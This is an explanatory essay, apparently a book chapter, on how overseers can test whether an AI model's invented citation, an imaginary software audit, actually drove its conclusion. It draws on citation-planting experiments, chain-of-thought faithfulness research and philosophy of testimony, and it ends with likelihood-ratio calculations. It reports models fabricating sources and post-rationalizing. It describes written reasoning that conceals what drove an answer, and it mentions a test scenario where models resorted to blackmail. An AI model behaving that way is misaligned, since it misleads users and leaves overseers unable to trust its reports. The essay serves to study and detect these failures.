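A model that invents an audit is in the reverse of the juror's situation, because it has no real audit to support its answer, but the answer may still depend on the sentence describing one. Philosophers and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but we can ask whether the sentence affected the answer either way. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

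### Citation faithfulness and the planting test

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the causal question to citations. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a model answers from them. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. *Citation faithfulness* also requires that the source actually influenced it. If s is a statement, A is the set of documents the system retrieved and a is the cited document, the citation (s, a) is faithful when

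1. a belongs to A,
2. a supports s, and
3. a had a causal effect on s.

An invented source fails the first condition, because no system can retrieve it, and a real source that doesn't back the statement fails the second. The third is hard to check because the output can look the same whether or not the model used the source. A model given a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany will answer "Berlin" and cite the document, whether it took the answer from the document or from memory. *Post-rationalization* means reaching an answer first and attaching a source afterwards.

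Wallat and colleagues tested for it by planting words:

1. Give the model a question and several retrieved documents, and record its answer and citations.
2. Copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. Ask the same question again with the altered document in place.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

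The bare phrase contains no information about the question. If the model switches its citation to the altered document, matching words were enough to cause the switch.

The model was Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. The model cited the altered document in 57 per cent of cases when that document was relevant but previously uncited, in 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else, and in 12 per cent when it was chosen at random. The headline figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the highest of three rates for one model. It measures how often the model cited a document for a planted phrase, which is not quite the same as how often its ordinary citations played no part in producing the answer.

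Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 and added a control without planting. They ran the same documents without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Khan and Bhuyan used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four words at a time in passages it could cite. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the Ledger passage was still available.

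In their main version, the words go into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited. The control rate there has to be zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model ran without randomness. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the rate is 79 to 90 per cent with planting and 100 per cent without it, because the model was already citing those passages.

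The main version gave these rates for the base model and for three search agents that other researchers had trained from it:

| Data set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

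The agents were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also made citations more faithful and found no improvement. Their samples were probably large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so there could still be a smaller benefit. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four data sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 points. These results are not very surprising, since the rewards didn't depend on which passage the model cited.

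The control can't explain why these rates are so far below 57 per cent, because it subtracts nothing in the comparable version. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63 to 70 per cent of all cases. Even if every omitted case had been faithful, their rate would still be about 36 to 40 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the choice of planted words or other details of the set-up. An overseer shouldn't assume that either figure applies to a different system.

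The repeat has other limits. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and switched off the agents' own searching, so the null result might not hold when an agent chooses its sources. They also point out another possible explanation for their results. Planting puts the words in the passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this happened.

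Both experiments used only real documents, and words can't be planted in a source that doesn't exist. They therefore bear only indirectly on fabricated citations, by suggesting that a model can choose a citation separately from producing its answer. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of this inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They swapped parts of its internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, to see which parts affected whether it cited. Whether it cited depended a lot on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. When they amplified the parts that promote citing, the model supplied over 90 per cent of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no change in the accuracy of its answers. The questions were simple and factual, and a model may cite differently when writing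 a long report.

Models may also invent references out of a habit of citing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) hypothesizes, but did not test, that developers reward newer models for citing what they find with search tools, and that the models keep citing when the tools are missing. If this is right, many invented references are added out of habit, and the models' conclusions don't depend on them.

### How an early invention can steer later text

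In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues gave 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were too hard to answer in a single step, such as whether a large number is prime. Over 95 per cent of the time, the models began with "yes" or "no", often wrongly, and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but in a separate session it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its false supporting claims as false in a new session, and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

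Zhang and colleagues call this *hallucination snowballing*, in which an early mistake leads a model into further mistakes that it would not otherwise make. The answer did not depend on the invented factors, since it came first. The wrong answer led the model to invent them, but invented evidence can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering, error rates fell to zero on one task, at most 10 per cent on another and at most 30 per cent on the third. In some of the remaining failures, a false statement early in the reasoning led to errors in later steps.

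Those two models are long out of date, but newer ones show a related effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to make errors when its earlier errors are still in the conversation. Keeping only the most recent turns helped, but asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same line of research found that the effect disappears when models write out their reasoning before each answer. The tasks were dictionary lookups and running sums, though, and a model can catch a wrong sum by redoing it, which it can't do with an audit.

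The nearest evidence about citations themselves comes from *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), which tested seven models on true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. An invented citation raised every model's error rate on true claims, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. On false claims, it made three models more accurate and three less accurate, and hardly affected the seventh. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models. So a citation can change what a model writes next, but the overseer can't assume that it pushes the model towards agreeing with the claim. The researchers put these citations in the prompts, and citations that a model invents itself might have a weaker or stronger effect.

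### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, but reading it may not show an overseer whether the invented audit mattered. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biased hints in users' messages and checked whether models mentioned the hints when their answers changed. The models often followed the hints without mentioning them.

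Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways written reasoning can mislead. It may justify an answer the model had already settled on. The model may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the wording may carry content that an ordinary reader can't see. Hints help detect the first problem, altering the reasoning helps with the second, and paraphrasing it helps with the third, but no single test covers all three.

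Davies and Bearman reviewed what developers had published up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, so a newer model's reasoning is not always more faithful.

It may be especially hard to tell from a research agent's reasoning whether a source influenced its conclusion, because these agents get their documents through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention the tailoring if the information had come through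 a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The experiment tested preferences such as political leanings, so the result might not hold for evidence from documents.

Some of the reasoning a model writes makes no difference to its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer at once. Although the test used only problems where reasoning clearly helped, a Gemma model often settled on its final answer after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. When the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers gpt-oss-20b wrote after that point, its answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent when they changed a fifth of the numbers before it. Much of the later text looked like careful rechecking. A source that first appears after the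 model has settled on its answer probably did little to produce it, although most of the test consisted of mathematics and logic puzzles.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed individual sentences from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate the rest many times. In a scenario where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation read like the motive but had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which used similar methods, also found that planning and changes of approach usually mattered more than recalling facts. Citing an audit looks more like recalling a fact, but a recalled fact can still determine the conclusion when the rest of the reasoning depends on it.

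Macar and colleagues also studied influences that the model doesn't mention. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and moved it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, and its influence remained after the hint was removed.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Explanations from 18 models produced 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement in prediction, but 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five models making the predictions got the answer wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026)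 reports that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, whereas Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among commercial models.

Written reasoning is useful evidence about where an answer came from, but an overseer shouldn't treat it as a record of how the AI reached it. If later steps repeatedly use a detail from the invented audit, the overseer has good reason to suspect that the audit shaped the conclusion. The overseer learns less if the reasoning never mentions the audit, particularly when the product shows only a summary.

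### Tests an overseer can run

The easiest test is to check whether the conclusion or the source appears first in the model's full log. If the conclusion appears before any mention of the source, the source can't have produced it, because later text has no effect on earlier text. If the source came first, it may have influenced the conclusion, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. The order in the final answer isn't enough for this test, since the model may have mentioned the source earlier in hidden reasoning. Some products also add citations in a separate step. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, distinguish models that write citations along with the text from systems that match sources to finished text. In the second kind, the citations are added too late to contribute to the conclusion.

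The same test works on people. Dated drafts that contained Deloitte's findings without the invented books would support the firm's account much better than its assurance does.

A more direct test is to ask the same question in a new conversation, with the same genuine documents but without the invented source. An overseer with access to the model's programming interface may also be able to cut the log just before the source appears and let the model continue from there. Deleting only the reference is a poor test, because the text after it may preserve its influence, as the hint experiment showed. Writing a replacement by hand is also unreliable. Macar and colleagues found that sentences from elsewhere changed decisions much less than replacements the model had generated itself in that context.

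The overseer should then check whether the model has invented the same source again, because an answer that relies on it doesn't show what the model would conclude without it. Macar and colleagues often had to remove an idea several times before it stayed out of the reasoning.

If the model reaches the same conclusion without the source, it didn't need the source to get there. The source may still have influenced the original answer, since the model may have more than one way to reach it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) makes a related point about real documents: removing one can shift the probabilities inside a model without changing its answer. In the paper's worked example, one cited document had only a weak influence, while seven uncited documents changed the output. That is a single example from a very small model, but it is a reason to remove the genuine documents one at a time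 too, to find out what the conclusion did depend on.

If the conclusion changes, the source may have mattered, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. The overseer can sample many answers to tell these apart. If the model reaches the conclusion in 18 of 20 runs that start from the text with the audit, and in 17 of 20 runs without it, there is no sign that the audit mattered. If it reaches the conclusion in only 6 of 20 runs without the audit, the audit probably did matter. With 20 runs on each side, chance alone can produce a gap of about 30 percentage points when the model is evenly split, so small samples reveal only large effects. With 100 runs on each side, that gap falls to about 14 points.

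Any edit to a prompt can change the answer, so Khan and Bhuyan's control is worth copying. The overseer can remove an unimportant sentence of similar length and see how often the conclusion changes. There is evidence that the conclusion depended on the audit only if removing the audit changes the conclusion more often than that. Agreement across many runs shows that the conclusion is stable for that model and prompt, but it could still be false, because a model can repeat the same mistake from its training every time.

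The last test is to ask in a fresh session, with any memory feature switched off. The overseer should ask about the supporting claim by itself and in neutral terms, as Zhang and colleagues did, for instance "Has anyone audited this software?" If the model now answers that it knows of no audit, the earlier text probably led it to invent one. This answer doesn't settle whether the software is faulty, so the overseer should ask that in another fresh session. If the model mentions the audit again, the idea doesn't depend on the original conversation, but the repetition isn't evidence that the audit took place.

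All of these tests need the model that wrote the original answer, with the same settings and search tools. Vendors update and withdraw models, so the right version may be gone by the time somebody notices a fabricated citation. Asking a newer model about the welfare software reveals little about what the old model's conclusion depended on.

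## How much the model's word is worth without the citation

After the overseer discards the invented audit, they still have the model's assertion that the welfare software is faulty. The first worked calculation gave that assertion no weight, so the odds went back to 1 to 1 when the audit turned out not to exist. That is about right for some models and subjects, but for others it throws away useful evidence.

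Philosophers have argued about a general version of this problem since the eighteenth century, because we learn most of what we know about history, science and other people from what others tell us. They disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker, and so about how much of that entitlement remains when the speaker turns out to have made something up.

### When a hearer may take somebody's word

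Reductionists hold that a hearer needs good reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't rest on more testimony. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in 1748, tracing our confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). The chief argument for reductionism is that without this requirement, people could reasonably believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no particular reason for doubt.

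An obvious objection is that nobody has checked much testimony. A person who wants to confirm what one historian says usually consults another, so the check relies on testimony too. James Van Cleve replies that he has confirmed thousands of small reports, such as directions to a restroom or a claim that there is beer in the fridge. He thinks it matters how many of his checks came out well, not how many of his beliefs he has checked.

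Elizabeth Fricker and other *local* reductionists require only that a listener have reasons to trust this speaker, on this occasion, about this kind of subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, critics object that even this is too demanding, because it would mean that a traveller couldn't learn the way to a hotel from a stranger and a three-year-old couldn't learn anything from a parent.

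A reductionist counts the invented audit as a failure in the model's track record. An overseer who has checked 200 of the model's conclusions about software and found 180 correct still has a decent reason to take its word, and one more failure hardly changes that. An overseer whose only check was the one that failed has no positive reason left to trust it. Local reductionism also requires the track record to cover the relevant kind of claim. Models often guess arbitrary details such as references, so a poor record on references doesn't by itself establish a poor record on software faults.

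Non-reductionists think a hearer may believe a speaker by default and needs a reason only to stop believing. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that if trust in other people came from experience, it would be weakest in childhood, but that is when it is strongest. Tyler Burge argues more abstractly that when somebody presents an intelligible statement as true, a hearer may take it at face value, because it appears to come from a rational source and reason is a guide to truth.

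The usual complaint is that this licenses gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently in English, that describes tigers eating their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the story but hardly has a reason to believe it. Critics of Burge in particular also object that he assumes the source's faculties are working properly. That assumption is a serious weakness when the source is a language model, which can produce an intelligible statement about a stranger's birthday whether or not it has the date.

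But the default holds only if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, and an invented audit is an undercutting defeater. The overseer then needs positive reasons to go on believing the model, as reductionists require from the start, so the two camps reach nearly the same conclusion about a source caught inventing evidence. A non-reductionist could object that each statement has its own default, so a false footnote removes the default only for the footnote itself. That seems too generous when the model offered the footnote as its grounds for the statement. The default can return if a new finding explains the problem away, such as a formatting tool having replaced a real audit with an imaginary one.

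On Lackey's hybrid view, the hearer needs enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This handles the cases of the traveller and the alien notebook fairly well. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, objects that hybrid views still suffer from the problems that motivated them, and a small child may well lack even weak reasons.

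On the hybrid view, after a fabrication the overseer has to settle both whether the model is reliable on the topic and whether there is good reason to rely on it. One can be true without the other. A vendor's impressive test results may still make it reasonable to rely on a model that is in fact very bad at questions about welfare software. Or the model may be excellent at these questions while the overseer, having seen only the fake audit, has no good reason to think so. Measuring the model's accuracy on such questions helps settle both issues.

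### Assurances and who can give them

A fourth group of philosophers thinks that focusing on reliability misses what happens when one person tells another something. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, and Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), argue that telling someone something gives them a reason to believe it that differs in kind from evidence. The speaker takes responsibility for its truth, much as someone does when making a promise.

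The main argument for this *assurance view* is that hearers can refer challenges to the speaker. In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel gives the example of a person who believes, on a friend's word, that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If somebody challenges the belief, the person can refer the challenger to the friend, who then has to defend it. If the friend's word were just evidence, the person would have to defend the belief alone.

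Lackey replies that someone who overhears the friend has received no assurance, yet seems to have just as good a reason to believe what the friend said. The assurance view also faces a dilemma, which *The epistemology of testimonial trust* describes. If an assurance is enough by itself, then an unreliable speaker can create a reason to believe something just by giving one. If it works only when the speaker is reliable, then the reason seems to come entirely from the speaker's reliability. Nickel's hardest case is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who based much of his published work on fraudulent data. Colleagues believed Stapel's assurances, which came with excellent credentials, and the assurance view seems to endorse their trust.

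On this view, an invented audit is a broken assurance, which gives the hearer a right to complain. But a model can't take responsibility for anything, so the hearer has to complain to a person or a firm, as the employment department did to Deloitte.

Nickel also points out that some assertions carry no assurance, such as a student's answers in a written exam. If Kalai and colleagues are right that developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing, then a chatbot's confident answer is more like an exam answer than a friend's word.

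### Whether a model's output is testimony at all

Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) thinks that current AI systems probably lack such intentions, which would mean their output isn't testimony. Some philosophers respond by introducing new terms, such as "AI-testimony", coined by Ori Freiman. Bell would keep the old definition and treat an AI *as if* it were a human testifier for questions where the resemblance holds, much as scientists use a simplified model.

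Christopher Green argues that machines can testify. When a bank's automated voice calls a customer about a suspicious payment, the customer can surely learn of the payment from the call, using the same abilities and having the same experience as with a human caller. Green therefore sees no point in a separate category for what machines tell us. Others insist that testimony is a speech act and that a speech act needs a conscious speaker.

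In another of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in evolution teaches it accurately because the job requires it. Lackey thinks the pupils come to know what they are taught. If they do, people can learn from a statement the speaker doesn't believe. One response is that the pupils are relying on the school board, which knows the lesson and stands behind it. A chatbot's reply about a particular piece of welfare software usually has no such backing, because nobody at the developer has read it.

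Whether the model counts as a witness or an instrument makes little difference to how far the overseer should revise their trust. A reductionist can ignore the dispute, because a track record is as useful for a thermometer as for a witness. Burge's default entitlement to believe what one is told might depend on the label, but the fabrication has already removed that default. The assurance view is the exception. If a model can't give assurances, there was never one to break, and the overseer should ask which person vouched for the work. The label still doesn't change the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the model asserts true and false things.

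### Pritchard and Magnus against trusting chatbots

Two philosophers have argued that a chatbot's word deserves less than its accuracy might suggest. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that current systems are usually right. The argument is that usually being right isn't enough:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it couldn't easily have failed.
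2. A source can be reliable without being safe. A parachute might open 99 per cent of the time and yet come close to failing on every jump.
3. Generative AI has no concern for truth, so it can easily produce falsehoods, including nonexistent sources, in surprising places.
4. Knowledge requires safety, so nobody gains knowledge merely by trusting generative AI.

In Pritchard's other example, a lottery ticket holder who concludes from the long odds that the ticket has lost is almost certainly right but doesn't *know* it, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know.

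The lottery example also suggests the best reply. The ticket holder may not know that the ticket has lost, but would be foolish to spend money as if it had won. An overseer mostly needs to know how probable the conclusion is, and Pritchard's argument doesn't change that probability. Pritchard thinks skydivers carry a second parachute for safety rather than reliability, but a second parachute also makes a fatal failure less probable, so someone who cared only about probabilities would pack one too.

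It is also hard to decide what counts as one source. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, observes that a person may add small numbers safely but long columns of large ones unsafely, so assessing "addition" as a single method is misleading. Similarly, a model may be safe on the boiling point of water but unsafe on which audits exist. Fricker also doubts that knowledge from testimony requires this kind of safety.

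Pritchard infers that models are indifferent to truth partly from how readily they concede an error when a user points it out. But being challenged may prompt a model to concede regardless of how it produced the original answer.

Sanford Goldberg describes a case in which unsafe testimony seems to produce knowledge. Somebody sees a milk carton in a fridge and reports that there is milk. The carton is usually an empty decoy left by a prankster, but today it is full, and the prankster is nearby and would have corrected a false report. The prankster's presence makes the hearer's belief safe. A natural reply is that the hearer is then relying on more than the testimony. Pritchard could accept that reply, since the paper allows that people can gain knowledge from generative AI when they combine its output with independent support.

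Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that people's usual methods for deciding whether to believe an unfamiliar source work poorly on chatbots. A chatbot can't be an authority, because it models what people write, not the world they write about. A convincing style is normally some sign of expertise, since people tend to learn the jargon and the substance together, but a chatbot can produce the jargon without the substance. Readers can still reject an answer that is plainly absurd, but plausibility is no reason to accept one.

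According to Magnus, testing the chatbot on a topic the user already knows doesn't help much either. ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good answer about the "argument from inductive risk" but terrible ones about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name. Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and someone who will also consult proper sources hardly needs the chatbot. Magnus also rejects a single reliability figure, because the error rate depends on the chatbot, its latest update, the topic and the wording of the prompt.

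Magnus tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and some of these points have since weakened. Naser's audit found that agreement between models is informative, at least for references. Magnus also says that chatbots give no warning when they are speculating, but current models often decline to answer. The point about a single figure is still right. It supports using narrower figures for a particular model, subject and type of question, which an overseer can often get.

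### How accurate models are without sources

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of the facts that models can recall unaided. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the test, which covers six subject areas. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones and get zero for declining to answer, so scores range from −100 to 100.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right (68 per cent) and scored 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 22 per cent wrong, declined the other 10 per cent, and was right about 76 per cent of the time when it answered.

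Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54, but was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which got 66 per cent right. It therefore got at most about 12 per cent wrong, and when it answered, it was right at least 85 per cent of the time. Fable answers more questions correctly, but an overseer who already has an answer in hand has more reason to trust it if it came from Gemini.

These figures go out of date quickly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* (2026) gives the earlier Gemini 3 Pro 54 per cent accuracy and a score of only 13, which implies that the model got about 41 per cent of all the questions wrong. The top score in Artificial Analysis' results was 33 in spring 2026 and 44 in September. An overseer reviewing a report from last year should use last year's figures.

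Accuracy also varies by subject. In the spring results, models from three companies led in the six areas, so the best model overall may not be the best for law or medicine. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) describes tests of four open models and GPT-4.1 on three sets of questions, from common misconceptions to medical exams. The models were less accurate on more specialised questions, but their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well throughout. A low confidence score may therefore still be informative in a field where the model's answers are poor.

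Models are much more accurate when they search. In Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scores 56 per cent from memory and 78 per cent with search, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 31 and 73 per cent. The memory and search scores come from separate sets of questions, so the gap isn't purely due to search. But *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compares models on the same kind of claim checks with and without search, and finds that search adds 27 to 42 percentage points. If the log shows that a model never searched, the overseer should use the figure for answers from memory, even if the product had a search tool.

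A model that doesn't know something can also decline to answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reports a test of five commercial models, without tools, on news from after their training. They declined 43 to 77 per cent of these questions, and at most 0.5 per cent of questions within their knowledge. An answer is therefore some evidence that the model has the information, with a likelihood ratio between about 1.7 and 4.3. It is far from proof, since even the most cautious model answered 23 per cent of the questions about news it couldn't have known.

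Many models will also state how confident they are. Statements of this kind are *well calibrated* if, for example, answers that a model gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. (Magnus uses "calibration" differently, for testing a source on things one already knows.) *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures this for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the average of

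(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the score punishes confident errors heavily.

Two of the models did better than the human tester. Several had reasonable accuracy but did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, presumably one that guesses and gives its true odds of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model's "I'm 90 per cent sure" without knowing how often that model is right when it says so.

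### Turning accuracy into a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a model's say-so is

LR = P(model asserts H | H is true) / P(model asserts H | H is false)

where H is the conclusion. Suppose H is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the model is equally good at recognising true and false cases. If it is right in a share *a* of the answers it gives, and declines equally often either way, the ratio simplifies to

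LR = a / (1 − a)

A model that is right 75 per cent of the time therefore has a ratio of 75/25, or 3. What that does to the probability depends on where the overseer starts:

| Accuracy when the model answers | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
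| 85% | 5.7 | 23% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 19 | 50% | 83% | 95% |

The model's accuracy equals the probability that its conclusion is true only if the overseer starts at even odds. If a model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes a claim that was only 5 per cent likely beforehand, the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true.

The short formula fails when a model leans towards one answer. Suppose a model calls 90 per cent of faulty programs faulty, but also 60 per cent of sound ones. On an even mix of programs it is right 65 per cent of the time, so the short formula gives a ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. The true ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, in favour of a fault when the model's answer is "faulty", and 40/10, or 4, in favour of soundness when its answer is "sound". Its "sound" answers are therefore much stronger evidence than its "faulty" ones. An overseer can estimate both rates by testing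 the model, under the same settings, on 50 programs with a known fault and 50 without.

The overseer can convert stated confidence in the same way, once they know how often the model is right at that level of confidence. For evenly balanced questions, a "90 per cent sure" answer has a ratio of 9 if such answers are right 90 per cent of the time, but only about 2.3 if they are right 70 per cent of the time.

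Benchmark averages probably overstate the accuracy of a model that has just invented a source. Models invent references most often where they have little information, so a fake audit suggests that the question was harder for the model than a typical test question. The ideal figure would be the model's accuracy on answers where it also invented a source, but the benchmarks above don't report it. An overseer who measures this should leave out the separate factor of two thirds from the earlier example, because the figure already accounts for the invention. Otherwise, the model's accuracy in its weaker subjects is a safer figure than its overall average. For an obscure question about one piece of welfare software, that could easily bring the ratio close to 1.

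## Revising confidence in the conclusion

Once the overseer has a likelihood ratio for the model's say-so, the calculation needs one more ratio, for how strongly the invention of a source counts for or against the conclusion. Let H be the conclusion, A the model's assertion of it, and F the finding that the cited source is fabricated. Then

P(H | A, F) / P(not-H | A, F) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not-H)] × [P(F | A, H) / P(F | A, not-H)]

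In words, the new odds are the starting odds, times the ratio for the say-so, times the ratio for the fabrication.

The formula follows from the multiplication rule for probabilities. The probability that the conclusion is true (H), the model asserts it (A) and the source is fabricated (F) is P(H) × P(A | H) × P(F | A, H). Replacing H with not-H gives the probability that the conclusion is false and the other two events still occur. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that the conclusion is true, given the assertion and the fabrication.

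The last ratio covers only cases in which the model asserted the conclusion. To calculate it, the overseer needs the fabrication rate for true assertions and the rate for false ones, not the model's general fabrication rate. The formula leaves out the support that the source seemed to give before the check, however detailed the reference looked.

### A worked example

This version of the welfare software example uses new made-up numbers, which give the model's say-so some weight. The overseer starts at even odds that the software is faulty. The model says it is, and that say-so has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The model also cites an audit, which the overseer takes as genuine and gives a ratio of 5, raising the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. The overseer then learns that there was no audit.

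What happens next depends on how often this model invents a source when it asserts something true, and how often when it asserts something false:

| Invents a source for true claims | Invents a source for false claims | Ratio for the fabrication | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 40% | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 5% | 40% | 1/8 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

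Counting cases gives the same answers. Assertions like this one are 80 per cent likely to be true on the model's say-so alone, so of 1,000 of them, 800 are true and 200 are false. At the rates in the middle row, the model invents a source for 160 of the true assertions and 80 of the false ones. Of the 240 assertions with an invented source, 160, or 67 per cent, are therefore true.

The overseer should never have been 95 per cent confident, because nobody had checked the audit. Suppose the model in the middle row cites a real, supporting source for 75 per cent of its true claims and 15 per cent of its false ones, which would give a ratio of 5. Then 760 true claims and 110 false ones come with a citation of some kind, so a claim with an unchecked citation is 87 per cent likely to be true. Checking raises this to 95 per cent if the audit is real and lowers it to 67 per cent if it isn't. The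 first part of the overseer's fall in confidence, from 95 to 87 per cent, only corrects the earlier mistake of treating an unchecked citation as a checked one.

A failed lookup is weaker evidence than a confirmed fabrication, which lowers confidence in the conclusion from 87 to 67 per cent. If the overseer has only a flag from a tool that catches every fabricated reference and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real ones, confidence falls to 68 per cent. A flag from a checker that wrongly rejects about half of good references, as GPT-5.1 did with database lookups, would lower it only to 83 per cent.

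### When a fabrication is evidence against the claim

In *Problems for Credulism*, Pryor (2013) illustrates rebutting and undercutting defeaters with a pet called Precious. Ernie says that Precious is a bird, which supports the claim that Precious can fly. If Orna says that Precious is a dog, she rebuts the claim. If Ursula says that Ernie was only guessing, she undercuts his word without taking a view on whether Precious can fly.

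The distinction can be put in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose evidence E supports H, so that its ratio is above 1, and the overseer then learns D. D undercuts E if E's ratio is closer to 1 among cases where D holds, that is, if

P(E | H, D) / P(E | not-H, D) is closer to 1 than P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

D is evidence against H in its own right if

P(D | H) / P(D | not-H) is less than 1

These conditions are separate, so one piece of information can meet both. McGrath allows for this too, since a defeater can in principle count against both the claim and the connection between the claim and its ground. Information can also undercut the evidence for a claim without lowering confidence in the claim. For example, an overseer might learn from one email that an audit was worthless and that a later, better test had found the same fault.

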